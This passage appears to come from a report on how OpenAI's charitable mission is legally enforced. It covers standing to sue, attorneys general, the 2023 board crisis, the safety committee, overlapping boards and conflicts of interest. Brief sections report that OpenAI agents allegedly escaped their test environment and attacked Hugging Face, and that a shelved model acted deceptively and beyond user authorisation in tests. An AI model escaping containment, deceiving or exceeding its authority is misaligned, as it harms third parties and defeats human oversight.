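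A donor can avoid this problem by writing such a right into the gift agreement, or by requiring the charity to return the money if it breaks the terms. In California, that would give the donor the kind of contractual or property interest that section 5142 recognises. Musk's right to sue as a donor was one of the disputed points in his case against OpenAI.

Some courts also let people sue if they have a special interest in a charity, meaning much more at stake than the general public. They normally have to belong to a small group that the charity exists to help. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court allowed employees of certain companies to challenge a foundation's plan to give away all its assets, because the foundation's charter had singled them out as beneficiaries.

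The broader a charity's purpose, the fewer people have a special claim to enforce it. It's hard to see who could make such a claim against OpenAI. A ChatGPT user is one of hundreds of millions, and someone who fears an AI catastrophe shares that risk with everyone else.

### Relators

A relator sues in the name of the people of California. According to Guerrero, applicants must explain to the attorney general why the case should proceed in that name, and the proposed defendant has 15 days to object. Relators who get permission must promise to pay all the costs of the lawsuit, and it's unclear whether they can recover their lawyers' fees even if they win.

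Relators can't change the complaint without the approval of the attorney general, who can take over the case or drop it at any time. They apparently also can't ask a court to remove a director under section 5223.

Musk applied for relator status against OpenAI, and the California attorney general refused. OpenAI informed the federal court of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office said that Musk had not adequately shown how joining his lawsuit would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, Musk had led an investor group's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

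A relator can help an attorney general who wants a case brought but lacks the staff to run it. Because the relator needs the attorney general's permission, this doesn't help when the attorney general doesn't want the case brought.

### The IRS

The IRS can enforce the tax rules, but it can't order a charity to follow its purpose. Revoking an exemption may hurt the public, because the charity then has to pay tax with money it could have spent on its mission.

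Atkins and colleagues note that the IRS examines less than one percent of exempt organisations each year. Anyone may report a charity to the IRS, but the agency must keep taxpayers' affairs confidential, so the person who complained may never learn the outcome. Outsiders also cannot easily sue the IRS for being too lenient. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the Supreme Court held that poor patients lacked standing to challenge the tax benefits of hospitals that had refused to treat them.

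| Who | Legal basis | What they must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's attorney general | Power to represent a charity's beneficiaries | Directors broke their duties or acted outside the purpose | Rarely intervenes |
| California's attorney general | Government Code section 12580 onwards; Corporations Code section 5142 | The charity operates or holds assets in California and has misused assets or departed from its purpose | Has a huge number of charities to supervise; Delaware law may govern the directors' duties |
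| Directors and officers | Corporations Code sections 5142 and 5233; section 5223 for directors only | They held office when they sued, and a breach or self-dealing took place | Suing may cost them their position; the California rules may not cover a Delaware charity |
| Donors | The terms of the gift; section 5142 | They kept a legal right over the gift, and the charity broke its terms | Most gifts come with no such right |
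| People with a special interest | Court decisions | They belong to a small group with more at stake than the public | A purpose that covers all of humanity creates no small group |
| Relators | The attorney general's permission | The lawsuit would serve the public | The attorney general can refuse, take over or drop the case |
| IRS | Section 501(c)(3) and related tax rules | The charity fails the tests for exemption, or insiders took too much | Can tax a charity but can't make it follow its purpose |

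### How far the public can rely on attorneys general

Most states have very few people to supervise charities. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, a 2016 survey led by Cindy Lott, counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016) reports that more than half of the offices had fewer than three full-time employees and almost a third had less than one. The Urban Institute found a relationship between the size of these offices and the scope of their enforcement.

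The survey is ten years old, but things have probably not improved much. Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources had stayed largely static, although the IRS had approved more than 300,000 new charities between 2020 and 2023.

California's attorney general told Guerrero's court that he couldn't "work alone" and that directors know far more than he does about how a charity uses its assets. When Guerrero wrote her opinion, the state had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets. OpenAI's valuation alone has since passed that amount. The California Department of Justice (2025) has nearly 6,000 authorised positions, but these include police officers and auditors as well as lawyers, and most have nothing to do with charities.

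Charities pay registration fees into a special fund, but California's *Government Code section 12587.1* directs that money to running the charity registry and enforcing registration and reporting rules. A long lawsuit about a lab's purpose would need money from elsewhere.

Delaware had to hire help to review OpenAI's restructuring. Its fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, conducted the talks with help from lawyers at the New York firm Pillsbury and financial analysts at the investment bank Moelis, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A spokesman for the attorney general said that the state does not often intervene at this level, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. A small office can evidently deal with a trillion-dollar company for a few months if it hires outside experts, but monitoring the company every week for years would be harder.

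#### Political and economic pressure

Voters in both states elect their attorney general. An elected official may gain from suing a famous company, but may also hesitate to offend powerful people. The lower court in Turner's case acknowledged that political concerns can discourage an attorney general from investigating "respectable trustees and corporate officers".

Companies also have ways to reach attorneys general that most citizens don't. WHYY's *Junket to play with giraffes* reported that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had taken corporate-paid trips to resorts. Thomas Jones of the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative watchdog group, told WHYY that lobbyists on such trips get access that an ordinary citizen can't arrange. The trips had no reported connection with OpenAI, so they are evidence of a general weakness, not of favouritism in this case.

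OpenAI's economic weight puts pressure on state officials. According to an August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times, California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who seriously damaged either company could therefore damage the budget that funds his own department. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and they can move their incorporation to another state if Delaware's officials get a reputation for interfering.

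Even so, both states pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring, and California sued it in the same year as the investment boom. The industry's size evidently didn't stop Bonta from acting. It may have affected what he asked for and when, but nobody outside his office can tell.

An enforcer with the money and will to act may still lack information. Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena before it sued, yet it complained that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to share information.

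### Should only the state be able to sue?

The main argument for leaving enforcement to the state is that private lawsuits could ruin charities. A charity that does anything controversial has opponents, and if each of them could sue, the charity would spend its donations on lawyers. An attorney general can weigh the public interest and reach one settlement that binds everybody.

This argument is stronger than usual for AI labs, because their most determined critics include their competitors. Meta and Musk both had rival labs when they tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. In April 2026 it also asked both of them to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls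 for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. But OpenAI has its own interest in leaving enforcement to the attorneys general, because a company that has already reached an agreement with its regulators would rather not face anyone else.

The argument against exclusive state enforcement is that attorneys general miss things, act late or decide not to act. Law360's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) describes Musk's complaint that Delaware had "dropped the regulatory ball". Jennings opened her review in October 2024, more than five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. She had less to object to in the early years, while the nonprofit was clearly in control and profits were capped, but the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 was a good reason to start a review sooner.

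An attorney general can also disagree with the people who know the charity best. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), a minority of trustees wanted to stop the majority from changing what the college taught. The attorney general decided that the changes would not harm the public and refused to let the minority sue as relators. The California Supreme Court let them sue anyway. It reasoned that trustees are few, are responsible for the charity and are best placed to notice a breach.

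Guerrero used the same reasoning in Turner's case and added that any money recovered goes to the charity, not to the director who sued. This seems a sensible compromise because it keeps out competitors and strangers but lets in people who have both a duty to the charity and access to its records. However, it only works if someone on the board is willing to sue. If every director agrees with the chief executive, or has a stake in the business, the public must still rely on the attorney general.

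### A dedicated regulator in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a specialist agency, the Charity Commission, supervises charities. It can demand documents, open a formal inquiry and, in serious cases, suspend or remove trustees without first going to court. People with an interest in a charity may sue, but they usually need permission from the Commission or a judge, which prevents most harassing lawsuits. Ministers cannot direct the Commission's decisions.

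A group of staff at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested this system in 2025 by complaining to the Commission. The institute is a charity that depends heavily on government funding. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair, and the institute later said it would do more work on defence and national security. The staff listed eight concerns and warned that the government's threats over funding could make the institute collapse, according to Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints*.

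The Commission first said it was assessing whether it had any role, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. The institute said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees its funding, had received an earlier whistleblowing complaint and that an independent investigation had found no concerns. By early September the Commission had opened a compliance case and the chief executive, Jean Innes, had announced her resignation, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). It's hard to say how much the complaint contributed to her departure, because the government was also pressing for change.

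The Commission ended the case by giving the trustees formal advice and guidance about their legal duties, and did not remove anyone. Jennifer Sigafoos, a legal academic, took the outcome to mean that the Commission wasn't fully satisfied with what the trustees had done.

People often disagree about what it means when a case ends in formal guidance. After a case against the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, also ended this way, the institute's chair said the Charity Commission had taken nearly two years to dismiss the complaint. Jolyon Maugham, whose campaign group the Good Law Project was on the other side, replied that the Commission "doesn't issue formal advice and guidance where none is needed", Civil Society reported. The Commission's own account would help settle such disagreements, but under the policy in its *Case concluding statements*, if it has not opened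 a formal inquiry, it publishes one only in exceptional cases.

UKRI, which funds the Alan Turing Institute, had more influence over the institute's direction. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called for significant change and a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine. A frontier lab that relies on private investment has no such public funder.

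Still, the staff got a specialist regulator to look at their complaint without hiring lawyers or proving standing. OpenAI's employees can also report concerns to California's attorney general, whose office has publicly asked for information about the company. But the attorney general has to divide attention between charity complaints and all the office's other work. The Commission handles only charities, though it oversees about 170,000 of them and has no particular expertise in AI.

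### Proposals to change California's law

Campaigners have tried to reduce California's dependence on its attorney general. In 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the state assembly, proposed AB 501, a bill that would have stopped AI research charities like OpenAI from converting into for-profit companies. The ban would have left the attorney general with much less to negotiate about. But that April, amendments replaced the bill's whole text with rules about aircraft liens (creditors' claims on aircraft).

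Late in 2025, supporters of tighter control proposed ballot initiatives to create a state body that would oversee AI charities and their restructurings. Ballot initiatives let California's voters pass laws without the legislature. An ordinary initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures to get on the November 2026 ballot, and sponsors usually pay a company millions of dollars to collect them. The proposed body did not exist when California sued OpenAI that month, so the attorney general still decided whether to sue.

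## What the charity's own board can do

The charity's directors are supposed to know what the lab is doing, and they can give orders without going to court, whereas an attorney general watches from outside and usually has to sue to change what the lab does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but five days later it agreed to take him back.

### The board's powers

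In 2023 the nonprofit managed the business itself, so its directors could dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote. Since the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI Group has had its own board, which hires and dismisses its executives. To dismiss an executive, the Foundation's directors would have to persuade that board to act or replace its members. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain called this "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit used to have, as quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (May 2025).

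The Foundation's Class N shares let it do more than choose directors. Under the 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or (with an exception for some acquisitions) create other shares that carry a vote on directors;
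- change its founding documents in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares.

This list doesn't cover everyday decisions about prices, hiring or computing contracts, or selling investors shares that carry no vote on directors. The Foundation relies on its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model, to control what the company releases.

The Foundation's directors also decide whether it ever gives up its Class N shares, so they could vote away most of their own power.

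### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board shrank from nine directors to six during 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three directors came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four directors could dismiss Altman.

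Sutskever described the preparations when lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until Altman's allies were not a majority of the board. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with the other people involved.

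- Friday 17 November: Four directors dismissed Altman on a video call, removed Brockman as chair and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but nothing came of it.
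- Sunday 19 November: Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.
- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
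- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point.

The board gave in because it would soon have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff. No court or regulator took part, and the investors had no legal right to vote the directors out.

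#### Staff equity

Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer, in which a buyer offers a set price. That price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. A former employee who signed the letter told Lovely that people had "millions of dollars on the line".

OpenAI disputes that money explains the letter. In May 2025 its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for calling the staff's reaction a cash grab. One anonymous ex-employee can't speak for 700 people, and this one also said that many colleagues didn't really trust Altman but thought the company would die if they didn't sign. Still, nobody disputes that the tender offer was under way. Employees had a reason to want the company kept together whether they cared only about the mission or only about the sale.

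#### Microsoft's offer

Seven hundred OpenAI employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft could hire them all, which normally no employer could do. Microsoft publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay, and it already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could not have stopped them, because California law generally doesn't let employers enforce non-compete clauses. Lovely thinks this threat probably played a pivotal role in the board's decision, and the timing supports his view.

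Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board, but it had influence because it offered jobs to the company's staff. Once they could leave for Microsoft, the charity's legal control of the company gave the board much less power.

#### The board's silence

The directors never explained what Altman had been less than candid about. Shear, whom they chose as chief executive, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Employees therefore had to decide whether to support a chief executive they knew without knowing the details of the accusation against him.

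In May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that an outside review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it removed Altman after losing trust in him, but that his conduct did not require removal. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen that removing him would destabilise the company. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and blamed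 the board's inexperience.

During the crisis, executives argued that letting OpenAI collapse would violate the directors' duty. Toner reportedly replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. Her view had a legal basis, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and OpenAI's Charter allows for someone else to achieve it. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the crisis did not qualify. Directors who are willing to lose the company need to convince other people that the circumstances are extreme, and OpenAI's directors had not tried to do so.

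A board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive today could avoid some of those mistakes by investigating first, lining up a successor and publishing its reasons on the first day. But the financial pressure would be greater. Employees' stakes are worth far more than in 2023, and the Foundation now has its own 26% holding to lose, which OpenAI said was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. A board is more likely to use its power to delay one model for a few weeks, because that puts much less of this wealth at risk.

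### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reported that Altman was one of the directors who led it, so the chief executive was helping to supervise the safety of his own products. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's practices and recommended changes, including changes to itself. From September 2024 it was chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member. The Decoder listed the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Managers had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it shared with the full board the power to delay a release.

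The 2025 agreement wrote the committee's position down in a document that a state can enforce:

- Authority: The committee oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
- Power to halt: It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
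- Chair: The chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group.
- Information: The chair may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about safety.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). But before October 2025 the board could have taken that authority away at any time. The Foundation must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

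The power to halt a model that has passed every threshold is unusually strong, because a company normally sets its own thresholds and can make them lenient. Kolter's committee can use this power if it considers a safety measure necessary, without having to show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

The right to information is mostly a right to see what OpenAI Group's board sees. Observing that board's meetings won't help Kolter if managers don't tell it about a problem or don't know about the problem themselves. That may have happened in July 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and that by its own account it learned of the attack days later from the victim. The agents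 were running on experimental models, so a committee that concentrated on releases would have had no occasion to examine them. The committee's authority over development seems broad enough for it to order a halt to dangerous testing, although the agreement explicitly mentions only releases.

The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs, so they need staff to look into such things. The 2025 agreement does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, claims that it does. The agreement does oblige OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation employees, research and technology free of charge if the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacked staff, that would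 therefore be largely the Foundation's fault.

### Whether the committee has ever stopped a model

There is no public evidence that it has. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say whether it had, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI has delayed models. In July 2025 it postponed one whose trained values anyone would be able to download. Altman announced on X that the company needed time for more safety tests, Analytics Insight reported. He said "we" had made the decision and did not credit the committee.

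The larger delays came in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the decision on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and that the framework had already committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

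The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters about the pause (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, judging that it had put the necessary safeguards in place (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It announced Astra's release on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI did not mention the committee or name the person who had made the decision in any of these four announcements.

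The same is true of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In tests it had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and gone beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The company had also just halted the training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which attributes that decision to "OpenAI" too.

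Managers probably made all of these decisions, since they announced them and based at least the August pauses on a company policy. But the committee may have privately insisted on some of them. It has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. By the time of that report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what he thought of its approach.

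A committee with a real veto may never have to use it, because managers will hold back any model they expect it to reject. Its public record would then look the same as that of a committee that never objects to anything. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference, without revealing anything about the models, by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how many it delayed or changed.

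### Two boards with almost the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and OpenAI's announcements confirm this count. In mid-2026, OpenAI's website listed eight Foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter sat on both boards. In July the Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, were joining both. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only. He and Kolter attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

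OpenAI says it overlaps the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This makes some sense. The directors in 2023 complained that they didn't know what the company was doing, and directors who also sit on the company's board should know more. Two separate boards might also quarrel over every decision.

The drawback is that the same people are on both sides when the interests of the charity and the company conflict. Delaware's Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who were also Signal executives had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They didn't show it to UOP's other directors. The court held that someone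 who sits on two boards owes each company undiluted loyalty, and it suggested that an independent committee should have negotiated the price.

The 2025 agreement removes this conflict for decisions about safety and security. On these, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, so a director on both boards has the same duty on each. The conflict remains for other matters, such as how much free research the company must give the Foundation, or whether a new share issue dilutes the charity too much. The agreement requires directors on both boards to take annual training about their two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, a company employee, helps give this training, including the part about duties to the charity.

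The overlap also weakens the Foundation's main power over the company. If the Foundation wanted to replace the whole board of OpenAI Group, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own removal. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need at least four of those nine votes for a simple majority.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He keeps his government post, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

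Christiano is much more worried about AI than company directors usually admit to being. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, which he stressed were rough personal beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's decisions can't yet meet that standard because they are confidential.

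The 2025 agreement required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its own board. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline, during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move. It may have been, but his vote counts the same whatever OpenAI's motive.

Whether the appointment met the requirement is less clear than the campaigners assume. Under the agreement, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, one of the directors serving then had to leave the company's board. That reading fits OpenAI's website, which described a Foundation director who would "transition" to that role. If "current" means in office when the year ends, a new director is enough. Following the looser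 reading added an independent expert but left in place every existing director who sat on both boards. Between mid-2026 and September, the share of directors on both boards fell only from seven in eight to nine in eleven.

### Directors with outside interests

Directors can also have a conflict because of what they own. Suppose that a lab's director holds shares in a chip maker, and the lab wants to buy its chips. A well-run board handles this in three steps:

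1. Disclosure: The director tells the board about the stake, including its size, before negotiations begin.
2. Recusal: The director stays out of the negotiations, the discussion and the vote.
3. Independent review: Directors with no stake compare the deal with the alternatives, if necessary with their own advisers, and record why they chose it.

Under federal tax rules, a charity's deal with an insider is presumed reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on comparable prices and wrote down their reasons at the time. For charities formed in California, section 5233 goes further. Unless a court or the attorney general approves a self-dealing transaction, the board must have investigated and found that it could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort.

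The Musk litigation brought several such stakes at OpenAI to light. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal holdings at more than $2 billion, spread over roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It cites these cases:

- Cerebras, a chip maker, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in it.
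- Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
- Sierra, a software company that Taylor runs, is an official partner of OpenAI, whose two boards he chairs.

The stakes alone don't prove that anyone did anything wrong, though the campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and buys it from many suppliers. The Cerebras contract could be an excellent deal for the mission if the people who approved it had no stake in the company and would have chosen it regardless of who did. *OpenAI Report Card* offers no evidence that the three men hid their holdings from the board or voted on the contract.

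OpenAI has defended its handling of such conflicts. After WilmerHale's 2024 review, OpenAI said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. A few months later the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Altman's investments, and Taylor replied that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about what he owned. Altman had also recused himself from OpenAI's talks with Helion. These answers predate the Cerebras contract, so they don't cover who negotiated it or what other offers OpenAI considered.

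OpenAI Group had seven directors when it signed the Cerebras contract, because Vélez and Vince had not yet joined. By the campaigners' account, only two of the seven, Altman and D'Angelo, held stakes in Cerebras (Brockman is not on the board), so the other five could have reviewed the deal independently. The 2025 agreement requires the company to have "robust" conflict policies and an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors, but OpenAI Group's board itself decides who counts as independent. OpenAI lists D'Angelo, an original member of Kolter's safety committee, as an independent director, but a director with a stake in a chip supplier should not judge that supplier's contract.

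Recusal works less well for a chief executive. Altman can leave the room for a vote on Cerebras, but the people who negotiate with Cerebras ultimately work for him and may know what he owns. He also can't recuse himself from deciding how much computing power and electricity OpenAI needs, a decision that affects the value of several of his holdings. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, he gains personally when OpenAI pays a higher price to a supplier he partly owns, and he loses nothing directly.

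A board could solve this by asking Altman to sell his stakes or place them with an independent trustee to sell. It could also require directors who have no stake in these companies to approve every contract with them, and publish a list of the contracts each year. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

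## Reviewing a restructuring and valuing the charity's share

A bad restructuring can do a charity more harm than a bad supply contract because the charity can permanently lose control of its main asset. The directors who vote on a restructuring may also run the new company or own part of it. State attorneys general therefore try to examine these deals before they close, because courts find it very hard to unwind them afterwards.

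### The steps of a review

A charity that wants to sell, dilute or reorganise its main asset usually goes through five steps with the state:

1. Notice: The charity tells the attorney general what it plans. Section 5913 of California's Corporations Code requires 20 days' notice before a nonprofit disposes of all or nearly all of its assets.
2. Documents: The attorney general's staff ask for contracts, board minutes, financial forecasts and the names of everyone who stands to gain.
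3. Valuation: An adviser with no stake in the deal estimates what the charity gives up and what it gets. The adviser may forecast the business's profits and discount them to today's value, look at similar companies, or start from the price that investors recently paid.
4. Fairness: The attorney general judges whether the charity gets enough, whether its directors bargained properly, and whether the proceeds will still serve its purpose.
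5. Decision: The attorney general objects, or lets the deal go ahead, often on conditions.

The attorney general's power to block a deal depends on the type of charity. Under section 5914, a nonprofit hospital in California can't sell to a for-profit buyer without the attorney general's written consent. For most other charities, the attorney general has to ask a court to stop the deal. A statement of "no objection" therefore means only that the state doesn't plan to sue over the deal, given what it knows.

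OpenAI's 2019 restructuring shows why the notice has to come before the deal. The coalition behind the San Francisco Foundation's petition argued that OpenAI should have reported the restructuring under section 5913. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office. But the report they cited was a registration filing from November 2020, about 20 months after the deal.

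### Hospitals and Blue Cross plans

Most of the experience with such reviews comes from health care. In the 1980s and 1990s many nonprofit hospitals and insurers became for-profit businesses. Their managers often expected to run the new companies and own shares in them, so they had a reason to undervalue the charity.

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint in 1993. It sold about a fifth of WellPoint to the public for roughly $500 million and kept the rest, along with control. It argued that it owed the public nothing because it was still a nonprofit and so had not converted. When consumer groups and legislators objected, it offered about $100 million for charity. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, eventually insisted on the full value. In 1996 two new foundations,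 the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received about $3 billion in cash and shares.

The charitable share grew about thirtyfold under review. A rising share price explains only a little of this growth, because the 1993 sale had already implied that WellPoint was worth around $2.5 billion, and Blue Cross had offered about 4% of that to charity.

Some reviews end the deal. In 1996 Sharp HealthCare, a hospital charity in San Diego, planned a joint venture with the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA. California's attorney general opposed it, partly because he thought it undervalued the hospitals, and Sharp gave up the plan. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the $1.37 billion sale of CareFirst, a Blue Cross insurer. He found that its directors had not properly sought the best price, and he criticised the large bonuses they had planned for executives.

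### The plan of December 2024

Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI didn't say what percentage the nonprofit would get or how the votes would be divided.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, noticed the gap on voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He also worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the company too much leeway to become a "normal company". *Not For Private Gain* later pointed out that the nonprofit's planned charitable projects had no explicit connection to AI safety.

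OpenAI also faced deadlines from investors to restructure. Investors in its October 2024 funding round could convert their money into debt if it had not become a for-profit within two years. The Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* reports that OpenAI completed a $40 billion round in March 2025 led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which could cut its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

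A deadline like this pressures a charity's board to accept poor terms. It also strengthens the attorneys general, because they can win concessions just by taking their time.

### The petition and OpenAI's reply

On 9 April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI and sue to block the plan. One of them was the California Endowment, which was created as a result of the Blue Cross review. The groups wanted him to value everything the charity owned, including its right to control OpenAI, at no less than $97.4 billion, and to transfer it to independent charities.

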